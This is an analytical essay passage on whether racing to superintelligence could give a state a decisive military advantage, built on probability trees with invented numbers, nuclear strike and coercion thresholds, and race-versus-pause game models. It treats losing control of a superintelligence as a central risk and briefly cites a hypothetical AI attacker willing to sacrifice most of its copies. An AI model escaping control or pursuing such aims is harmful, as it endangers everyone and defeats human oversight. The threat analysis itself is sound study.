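- **Avoiding high numbers.** If nobody will give any stage more than 90%, ten stages can't come to more than 35%.

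By late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of the nomination. The *Multiple stage fallacy* page on Arbital, an explanatory website, points out that this implies roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of getting through the convention if he did. Someone who had read about overconfidence might have hesitated to assign a probability that high to either stage. The page also warns that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

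This is consistent with Bar-Hillel's result. Her participants judged a chain's probability by intuition and overestimated it, while Yudkowsky is concerned with people who multiply the probabilities of the steps but set those probabilities too low.

But accepting high numbers, as he advises, risks overconfidence. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time. Even at a million to one, they were right only 90% of the time. These questions weren't forecasts, but the result is a reason to distrust a series of 99% estimates as well as a series of 50% ones. It also favours trees with a few large stages, because fewer small errors are multiplied together.

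*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that listing many alternatives can inflate the estimated probability of the whole argument. If people won't give any route less than 1%, their estimates for 100 independent routes imply at least a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, however far-fetched the routes are. If they actually believe each route has a 0.01% chance, the total should be about 1%.

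People have already had this dispute about the risk from AI itself. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the danger into six stages. He gave them conditional probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to a risk of about 5% by 2070. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that ruin is disjunctive, because a good outcome needs many things to go right and failure at any one of them could be fatal.

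Soares's reasoning doesn't support the race argument, even though that argument also relies on a list of alternatives. On his view, the outcome that can come about in several ways is the one where something goes wrong. For a state to win a decisive advantage and keep control of its AI, many things have to go right.

### A complete tree

Here is one tree for the whole race argument, with invented inputs that are not forecasts:

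```
Decisive advantage                               AND: all four
├── Capability and a sufficient lead             50%
├── Control, given capability and lead           60%
├── No successful interruption by rivals,
│   given capability, lead and control           70%
└── At least one of five routes works,           OR: any one is enough
    given everything above                       67% if independent

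40% if correlated
```

The chance of capability, control and no interruption is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21%. If the five routes each have an independent 20% chance, the chance that at least one works is 67%, and the probability of the whole argument is 21% × 67%, or about 14%. If the routes share a common cause like the one described earlier, the chance that at least one works is 39%, and the total is about 8%.

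The inputs must be defined carefully so that each doubt counts only once. The 60% is the chance of controlling a system powerful enough to be decisive. A rival that catches up counts against the lead, and a rival that sabotages the project counts as an interruption. Every route must also be complete and work against every rival.

The tree also shows what happens when the state doesn't succeed. With independent routes, 100 futures divide up like this:

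| Result | Futures out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Not enough capability or lead | 50 |
| Enough capability and lead, but no control | 20 |
| Control, but rivals interrupt the project | 9 |
| No interruption, but no route works | 7 |
| Decisive advantage | 14 |

With these numbers, the state is more likely to build a powerful system it can't control than to gain a decisive advantage. That result depends on the invented 60% chance of control. At 80%, the state would build a system it can't control in 10 futures and gain a decisive advantage in 19.

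Yudkowsky's objections apply to this tree too, because multiplying four middling probabilities inevitably gives a low result. Raising capability, control and freedom from interruption to 90% each brings the overall probability to 49% if the routes are independent, or 29% if they are correlated. Someone who accepts the 90% estimates and treats the routes as independent can reasonably think that decisive advantage is about as likely as not.

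Control may also be unnecessary for some routes, because they might work with AI weaker than superintelligence. An advocate who takes that view should add a separate branch for those routes, with its own estimates of the lead and of interruption. Raising the 60% would wrongly raise the estimate for the superintelligence routes too.

Dividing the argument differently can change the total without any new information. A sceptic could split capability, control and interruption into three steps each and give every step 80%, which sounds generous. The nine steps together would then have a probability of 13% instead of 21%, and the total with independent routes would fall from 14% to 9%. An advocate could replace the five routes with 15 narrower ones and give each 10%, which sounds cautious. The chance that at least one works would then rise from 67% to 79%, and the total to 17%. If a new division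 changes the total, the analyst should work out which probabilities changed and whether there was a reason to change them.

### Which inputs matter most

In the next table, one input at a time varies over a wide range while the others stay as they were:

| Input | Range | Total, independent routes | Total, correlated routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability and lead | 30–90% | 8–25% | 5–15% |
| Control | 30–90% | 7–21% | 4–13% |
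| No interruption | 30–90% | 6–18% | 4–11% |
| Chance of each route | 5–40% | 5–19% | 4–8% |
| Number of routes | 3–10 | 10–19% | 7–8% |

Because the tree multiplies its four main inputs, doubling any of them doubles the total. The lowest input has the most room to rise. If the routes are independent, the lowest input is capability and lead. Making it certain would raise the total from 14% to 28%, while ruling out interruption would raise it only to 20%.

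Adding routes raises the total much less. Going from five independent routes to ten raises it from 14% to 19%, about as much as raising control from 60% to 80%, and no number of routes can raise it above 21%. If the routes are correlated, ten give almost the same total as five because they all need the same favourable world, so an advocate would do better to argue that this world is likely than to add another route.

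The total also depends on when rivals interrupt. The 8% estimate is based on sabotage being equally likely whether or not the world favours the attacker. If rivals interrupted only in favourable worlds, the total would drop to 3%, even though the overall chance of interruption would still be 30%.

### Published estimates

Most of the writers discussed so far give no number for the chance of decisive advantage. Delaney's article on sabotage comes closest, but his figures are for different questions.

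His 70% is the chance that China will *expect* an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, meaning that the Communist Party would have lost power or China would no longer be a great power. The estimate is conditional on American capability and a large lead. He also says that China's beliefs are closely related to the truth but not identical to it.

China could lose its power in this way without the United States gaining any, because one of Delaney's reasons for the 70% is that an uncontrolled superintelligence might disempower both countries. In the illustrative tree, leaving interruption aside, a state with the capability and the lead has a 40% chance of losing control. It has another 40% chance of gaining a decisive advantage if the routes are independent, or 24% if they are correlated. If loss of control would always disempower China too, adding the two chances gives China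 a 64% to 80% chance of losing its power. Delaney's 70% is within that range, so someone could accept it and still think the United States would probably not gain a decisive advantage.

Delaney's two 60% figures, for effective Chinese sabotage and for the United States then backing down, are more useful for the interruption branch. Together they imply a 64% chance that sabotage doesn't slow American AI by six months or more if China is alarmed, and a 75% chance without that assumption. The tree's 70% is between the two, but a six-month delay wouldn't necessarily end an American lead. Delaney also considers only China, for simplicity, and notes that Russia may have more reason to attack because it can't compete in AI.

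*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives its estimates in words. It places "low credence" on AI undermining deterrence solely by destroying a rival's weapons. On whether the United States could overcome China's deterrent with a large enough lead in AI, its answer is "Probably not". That answer covers strikes, defences and persuasion together, so it could replace the tree's whole estimate for the five routes. The total would be about 5% if "probably not" means a 25% chance of success, and 2% if it means 10%.

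However, putting the essay's answer into the tree would count one doubt twice. The essay's main reason is China's own AI industry, which casts doubt on the American lead, and the tree's 50% for capability and lead already includes that doubt. The right input would be the probability of success given a lead large enough to matter, which would be higher.

For the control branch, one could use the 15% risk of catastrophe in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* as the chance of losing control. This would raise the chance of keeping control from the tree's 60% to 85%, and the total to 20% with independent routes or 12% with correlated ones. But Katzke and Futerman expect the risk to rise with the system's power, and the 15% is fixed, so on their view the chance of keeping control should be below 85%.

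## How much confidence racing and attacking each require

A 14% chance of decisive advantage would be far too low for a leader deciding whether to launch a disarming strike, but it might be high enough to frighten a rival into racing. Debates about decisive advantage involve at least three separate questions:

- Would the capability exist, so that an attempt to disarm or subdue a rival would succeed?
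- Would leaders trust it enough to act on it?
- Is the chance that somebody gets it high enough to justify racing?

The 14% estimate, which came from invented inputs, concerns only whether a state would get the capability, as does Pimpale's definition of a successful counterforce strike. The estimate is also a forecast made before any race. By the time a state had built its satellites and interceptors, its leaders would have a new estimate, which could be close to zero or certainty.

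### The break-even point for an attack

Leaders considering an attack can compare it with not attacking. Let G be how much better off success would leave them, L how much worse off failure would leave them, and p the chance of success. On average, the attack gains pG and loses (1 − p)L, so it is worthwhile only if:

p > L ÷ (L + G)

If failure costs 50 times what success gains, leaders need a confidence above 50/51, or about 98%.

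| Cost of failure, as a multiple of the gain from success | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 50 | 98% |
| 100 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |

The multiples are illustrative because nobody can measure the loss of a city against the gain from dominating a rival. The formula also ignores the people the attack would kill in the other country, so passing the threshold wouldn't make an attack right.

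Some failures would be milder than others. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Lalwani and Winter-Levy for 80,000 Hours, said that retaliation with five weapons seemed extremely different to her from retaliation with 300. Suppose half the failures lead to losses 50 times as large as the gain, and the other half to losses only five times as large. The average loss is then 27.5 times the gain, and leaders still need 96% confidence.

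The outcome leaders expect from waiting matters more. Suppose they fear that their rival is about to attack or dominate them, which makes waiting worse by 25 times the original gain. A successful attack would leave them 26 units better off than if they waited, instead of one, and a failed attack would leave them 25 units worse off, instead of 50. The break-even confidence falls from 98% to 49%. A frightened government could therefore find an attack worthwhile with a capability it would not have used in calmer times.

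### Trust in an untested capability

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that an attacker needs to be close to 100% certain, because it would be firing hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons based on that belief. Lalwani adds that even a president who believed an AI system's claim to have found every Chinese weapon might not be certain enough to attack, since nobody could test the capability in advance. She also doubts that any system could justify the claim, because that would require certainty that no countermeasure had fooled it. She cites Edward Geist's argument that AI could also help defenders deceive attackers.

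Suppose the AI system gives a strike a 99% chance of success, but the president thinks there is a 5% chance that the system has a hidden flaw, which would cut the strike's chance of success to 50%. His overall confidence is just under 97%, which is too low if he needs 98%. To reach 98%, he would have to believe the chance of a flaw is no more than 2%. As the experiment on causes of death showed, people are poor at judging such small chances.

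Leaders could also trust a system too much. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes "hype periods", when people think a technology works better than it does, and "trust gaps", when it works better than they think. Hype encourages automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine and stop looking for its errors. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an incoming American attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned and told his superiors. The article warns that automation bias could make a future officer in his position less likely to suspect an error.

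An adviser who trusted a targeting system too much could make the opposite mistake from a cautious president and recommend a strike that would fail. Leaders' caution offers some protection against the use of real capabilities, but hype could still lead them to act on capabilities they don't have.

Governments also take time to trust new technology. Winter-Levy says that even after an overnight breakthrough, a state would have to test the technology, revise its military doctrine and change its bureaucratic procedures, and that this usually takes much longer than the breakthrough. A state with a seven-month lead might lose it before its generals were ready to rely on the new system. In a crisis, though, a government might skip some of the testing.

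Mateusz points out that the United States did not attack Moscow in the 1950s or Pyongyang in the early 2000s, although it was far stronger than either opponent and wanted to keep its lead. These cases suggest that leaders hold back even when they have a large advantage. But neither opponent seemed about to acquire a technology that would leave the United States unable to defend itself, so American leaders had less to fear from waiting.

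If leaders would trust a working capability only half the time, and every route ended in an attack, the illustrative 14% chance of decisive advantage would give a 7% chance of domination.

### Threats instead of attacks

A state might not need to attack. Pimpale expects a country with a reliable disarming strike to have "enormous leverage" even if it never uses nuclear weapons, because it could credibly threaten to win almost any war. This is coercion, which an article in War on the Rocks describes as using threats to achieve political aims without a costly use of force.

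A threat can work at much lower odds of success than an attack, because the target must weigh the risk of refusing. Suppose the target would lose 100 units in an attack and five by giving in to a demand. If it expects to be safe after giving in, it should give in when it thinks refusal carries more than a 5% chance of attack. If giving in means losing its independence, a loss of 80 units, it should refuse unless that chance is above 80%. The figures are invented, but they show why a doubtful capability could win small concessions and still fall well short of domination.

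The target might also reason that an attacker who needs 98% confidence will probably not attack. To change the target's mind, the attacker would have to show it strong evidence, which would also help the target design countermeasures. If the target still refused, the attacker would have to back down or carry out an attack it might not trust to work.

Coercion depends on what the target believes, so a state could coerce a rival with a capability that doesn't work. The weaker side can also change its opponent's beliefs. The War on the Rocks article reports that survey respondents found Russian nuclear threats more credible, and were more willing to back down, when an automated system would carry them out. A state afraid of losing its deterrent could automate its retaliation for that reason, though leaders in a crisis may not react as the respondents did.

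Some attackers would need much less confidence. If a government cares so little about its cities that a failed attack would be only as bad for it as a successful one would be good, it breaks even at 50% confidence. In the discussion beneath *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a commenter describes a more extreme case, an AI that could accept losing 99% of its own side because the surviving copies could rebuild. If failure were only a tenth as bad for such an attacker as success would be good, it would need only 9% confidence.

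The essay expresses less worry that leaders will start a nuclear war to win it than that they will run greater risks to seize resources or get their way in negotiations. A government that cares little about its cities would also be harder to coerce by threatening them.

### Racing as a precaution

In one version of the race argument, even a modest chance that a rival will gain a decisive advantage may justify racing, because losing would be so bad. Katzke and Futerman, who oppose racing, give an example. The United States thinks that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 90% chance of controlling it and a 10% chance of losing control in a way that threatens human survival. If it doesn't build one, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will. China would then either lose control or gain a decisive advantage, and a state that cares only about its own survival regards these as equally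 bad. The United States therefore decides to build one, because it prefers a 10% risk to a 20% risk.

The calculation is valid, but it assumes that racing removes the whole 20% risk. If racing removed only half of it, the United States would gain nothing, because it would be accepting a 10% risk to avoid a 10% risk.

The requirements that limit an American project also limit a rival's. Suppose the rival faces the same invented odds as the state in the earlier tree. In 100 futures in which the rival tries and the United States holds back, the rival loses control in 20 and gains a decisive advantage in 14. All 34 are bad for Americans, because a superintelligence that escaped from a Chinese project would threaten them too. An American project with the same odds would lose control in 20 of 100 futures.

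If racing always stopped the rival, it would be safer only if the rival had at least a 59% chance (20 ÷ 34) of going ahead without an American race. With the correlated routes, the rival gains a decisive advantage in only eight futures, which raises the threshold to 71%. If racing only halved the bad futures caused by the rival, it would prevent at most 17 and cause 20, so it would be more dangerous even if the rival were certain to go ahead.

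A lower risk of losing control would favour racing, as would a belief that American superintelligence is much more controllable than Chinese superintelligence. The result also depends on how likely China is to go ahead alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank whose commentary opposes a ban, cites the Alibaba chief executive's announcement of a roadmap towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. The announcement is good evidence of one large company's ambitions, but weaker evidence of what the Chinese government would do if the United States offered to stop.

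### The same precaution on the other side

A modest chance of American domination gives China and Russia a reason to act too. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence could plausibly break nuclear deterrence, the two countries might rationally choose a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming too strong later. The targets could include data centres and chip factories.

Katzke and Futerman suggest that a rival might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or a few small nuclear weapons instead of a full nuclear strike, and hope that the war stayed limited. They add that a non-nuclear option could make an attack more likely, because it seems less likely to provoke full retaliation.

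Suppose a rival sees a 20% chance of American domination, and a limited attack would cut that to 5% but carry a 10% risk of nuclear war. If the rival regards domination and nuclear war as equally bad, attacking lowers its total risk from 20% to 14.5%. If it saw only a 10% chance of domination, which an attack would cut to 2.5%, attacking would raise its total risk from 10% to about 12%. These numbers are also invented, but if a 20% chance of domination is enough to justify an American race, it can also be enough to justify a rival's attack on it.

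Katzke and Futerman think a state could race without a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions, and they find a problem with each:

- Its rivals haven't realised how important superintelligence is. But then they aren't racing, and there is no need to race against them.
- It can hide its progress. That would be difficult, because rivals could watch its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers.
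- Its rivals think they might win. But the race would then have to be very close, which would leave no time for safety.

One piece of evidence cited for the danger of war is a simulation game in which the players who fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is suggestive at best, because players in a game don't have to live with the results of a war. Mateusz adds that even a state that expects to win might attack, to reduce its chance of losing as close to zero as possible.

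Winter-Levy gives a reason to expect more restraint. He told 80,000 Hours that states know what nuclear war looks like, but are far less certain what life would be like if another state won the race to AGI, or whether it would be so bad. Leaders who feel this way will give more weight to the risk of war than to the risk of domination. The same uncertainty should also make them less eager to race as a precaution.

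Rivals could make war more likely without attacking anyone. Pimpale expects that if major powers merely believe that AI may weaken their deterrents, they will have reasons to build more weapons, shorten their decision times and rely more on launch on warning. They would also have reasons to interfere with one another's satellites and to target the AI and chip industries behind them. This could happen years before anyone finished the satellites and interceptors an attack would need.

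### Comparing a race with a mutual halt

The precautionary example compares building superintelligence with letting China build it. Katzke and Futerman include a third possibility, that neither country builds it, in a simple game. Each state gets 10 points if both hold back and one point if both race. If only one races, it gets two points and the other gets none.

Let t be the chance that the other state will hold back. Holding back is then worth 10t on average, and racing is worth 2t + (1 − t), or 1 + t. Holding back is better if t is above one ninth, or about 11%, so with these payoffs it requires very little trust.

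Katzke and Futerman say their analysis would still hold if states only mildly preferred mutual restraint. A mild preference would keep a halt stable once each side was confident in the other, but states would need much more trust to start one than if the preference were strong. If mutual restraint were worth three points instead of 10, a state would need to be 50% sure that the other would hold back. At 2.1 points, it would need to be 91% sure.

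*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May 2026 that had not been through peer review, studies the choice in more detail. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that people can build it safely. Its model makes several assumptions:

- There are two states, and each decides only once whether to race or to pause.
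- If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. If the winner paused, there is none.
- A state that pauses moves more slowly but can still win.
- A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage.
- A catastrophe costs both states C, which can be larger than the value of winning.

Another quantity, σ (sigma), represents uncertainty about whether states can build superintelligence and what it would take. When σ is low, a small advantage in capability or speed usually decides the race. With a σ of 0.1, a state that races while an equally capable rival pauses has an 82% chance of winning, compared with 50% if both make the same choice.

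The model's formulas give two thresholds for C. Above the lower one, a state does better to pause if its rival pauses. Above the higher one, it does better to pause even if its rival races. For equally capable states, the thresholds are:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
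| 1 | 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | always | C above 2.0 |

With W at 1, the winner takes everything, and a C of 1.6 means catastrophe is 1.6 times as far below losing as winning is above it. Both states race if C is below 1.6, and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and the result depends on whether the states trust each other. In the model, a state that is far enough ahead can also pause while its weaker rival races to catch up.

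If the winner would probably gain a better bargaining position rather than a decisive advantage, W is lower, which lowers both thresholds. A state can therefore have good reason to pause even if it doesn't think catastrophe would be many times worse than defeat.

The thresholds depend heavily on quantities that nobody can measure. Doubling σ from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the higher threshold from 8.9 to 2.2. The model also leaves out cheating and verification, and according to the paper, adding more states would probably make a pause harder to sustain. But in the model one state still wins even when both pause, so with W at 1, each of two equal states has a 50% chance of being dominated. A halt that stopped anyone from winning would remove that risk, so the model may understate how attractive a real moratorium would be.

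The paper argues that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, and cites opinion polls, statements by scientists and the creation of national AI safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but not that leaders would put C above 1.6, let alone 8.9.

Pimpale is pessimistic about a treaty for another reason. He says a leading state has no incentive to sign one that helps only the state behind, and that arms control has worked only when both sides bore similar burdens. This is a serious obstacle to a treaty that covers only satellites or interceptors. A treaty to halt superintelligence could also protect the leading state from losing control of its own system and from a preventive attack, but that state would see this benefit only if it took those dangers seriously.

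### If nuclear deterrence survives

Goldstein and Salib argue that race advocates face a dilemma. If AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race won't "rule the world". If AGI threatens deterrence, everyone is in grave danger whoever wins, because states will take desperate risks to keep their ability to retaliate. If those efforts fail, the fear of retaliation will no longer help keep the peace.

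Race advocates can accept that a world without deterrence is dangerous and still want their country to be the strongest in it. Goldstein and Salib's point is more persuasive about the period before anyone has won, when rivals still have weapons and are adopting riskier ways to launch them. The eventual winner has to survive that period too. In an intermediate case, nobody knows whether deterrence still works. One side might make demands it thinks are safe, and the other might think it can still safely refuse.

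Losing the race would still be harmful even if deterrence survives. Goldstein and Salib observe that America's nuclear weapons didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion didn't threaten America's survival. A country with AGI could become much better at winning proxy wars, in which nuclear powers back opposing sides or fight over third countries. It might start more of them, without necessarily raising the risk of all-out nuclear war. If China won the race, the United States probably couldn't use nuclear threats to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. The United States would lose much of its power abroad but could still defend its own territory.

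Mateusz suggests that if states raced for a decisive advantage they couldn't reach, AI progress might stall, or companies might turn to more limited and profitable uses of AI. The United States and China might instead advance at about the same pace and settle into something like the Cold War, with proxy wars and displays of force. Mateusz thinks a war that grew out of such a standoff could be more destructive than any in history, especially if governments had given AI systems control over nuclear weapons.

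The United States might also gain a large lead that was not decisive. For example, it might be sure of eventually defeating China and its partners, but only with heavy losses. Mateusz complains that most race advocates don't say what it should do then. Amodei, an exception, proposes that a coalition of democracies use its military superiority to pressure adversaries, and offer them a share of AI's benefits, until they find it better to give up competing. Mateusz objects that this depends on keeping China from catching up, and that the lead would probably be short.

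The United States could try to extend its lead with cyberattacks, but Mateusz doubts that AI would make this easy. His example is Stuxnet, a cyberattack on Iran that took years to prepare. Much of the work went into gathering intelligence and creating the conditions for the attack, which is harder to automate than writing the code. China would be a harder target than Iran because it has more and better-trained technical staff. Mateusz made this assessment in early 2025, and AI has since become much better at finding software flaws. Pimpale cites Anthropic's Mythos model as an example, but still thinks AI is more likely to confuse or delay a nuclear warning system than to hack it outright.

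A state might race for an advantage only to keep its rival from having it, so Mateusz goes too far in concluding that racing is pointless if the United States would be unwilling to use the advantage. But racing for that reason is worth much less if neither side's lead could be decisive. Suppose losing the race would be only a tenth as bad as losing control of a superintelligence. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States would then be accepting a 10% chance of catastrophe to avoid a 20% chance of a Chinese victory, which would be no worse than a 2% chance of catastrophe.
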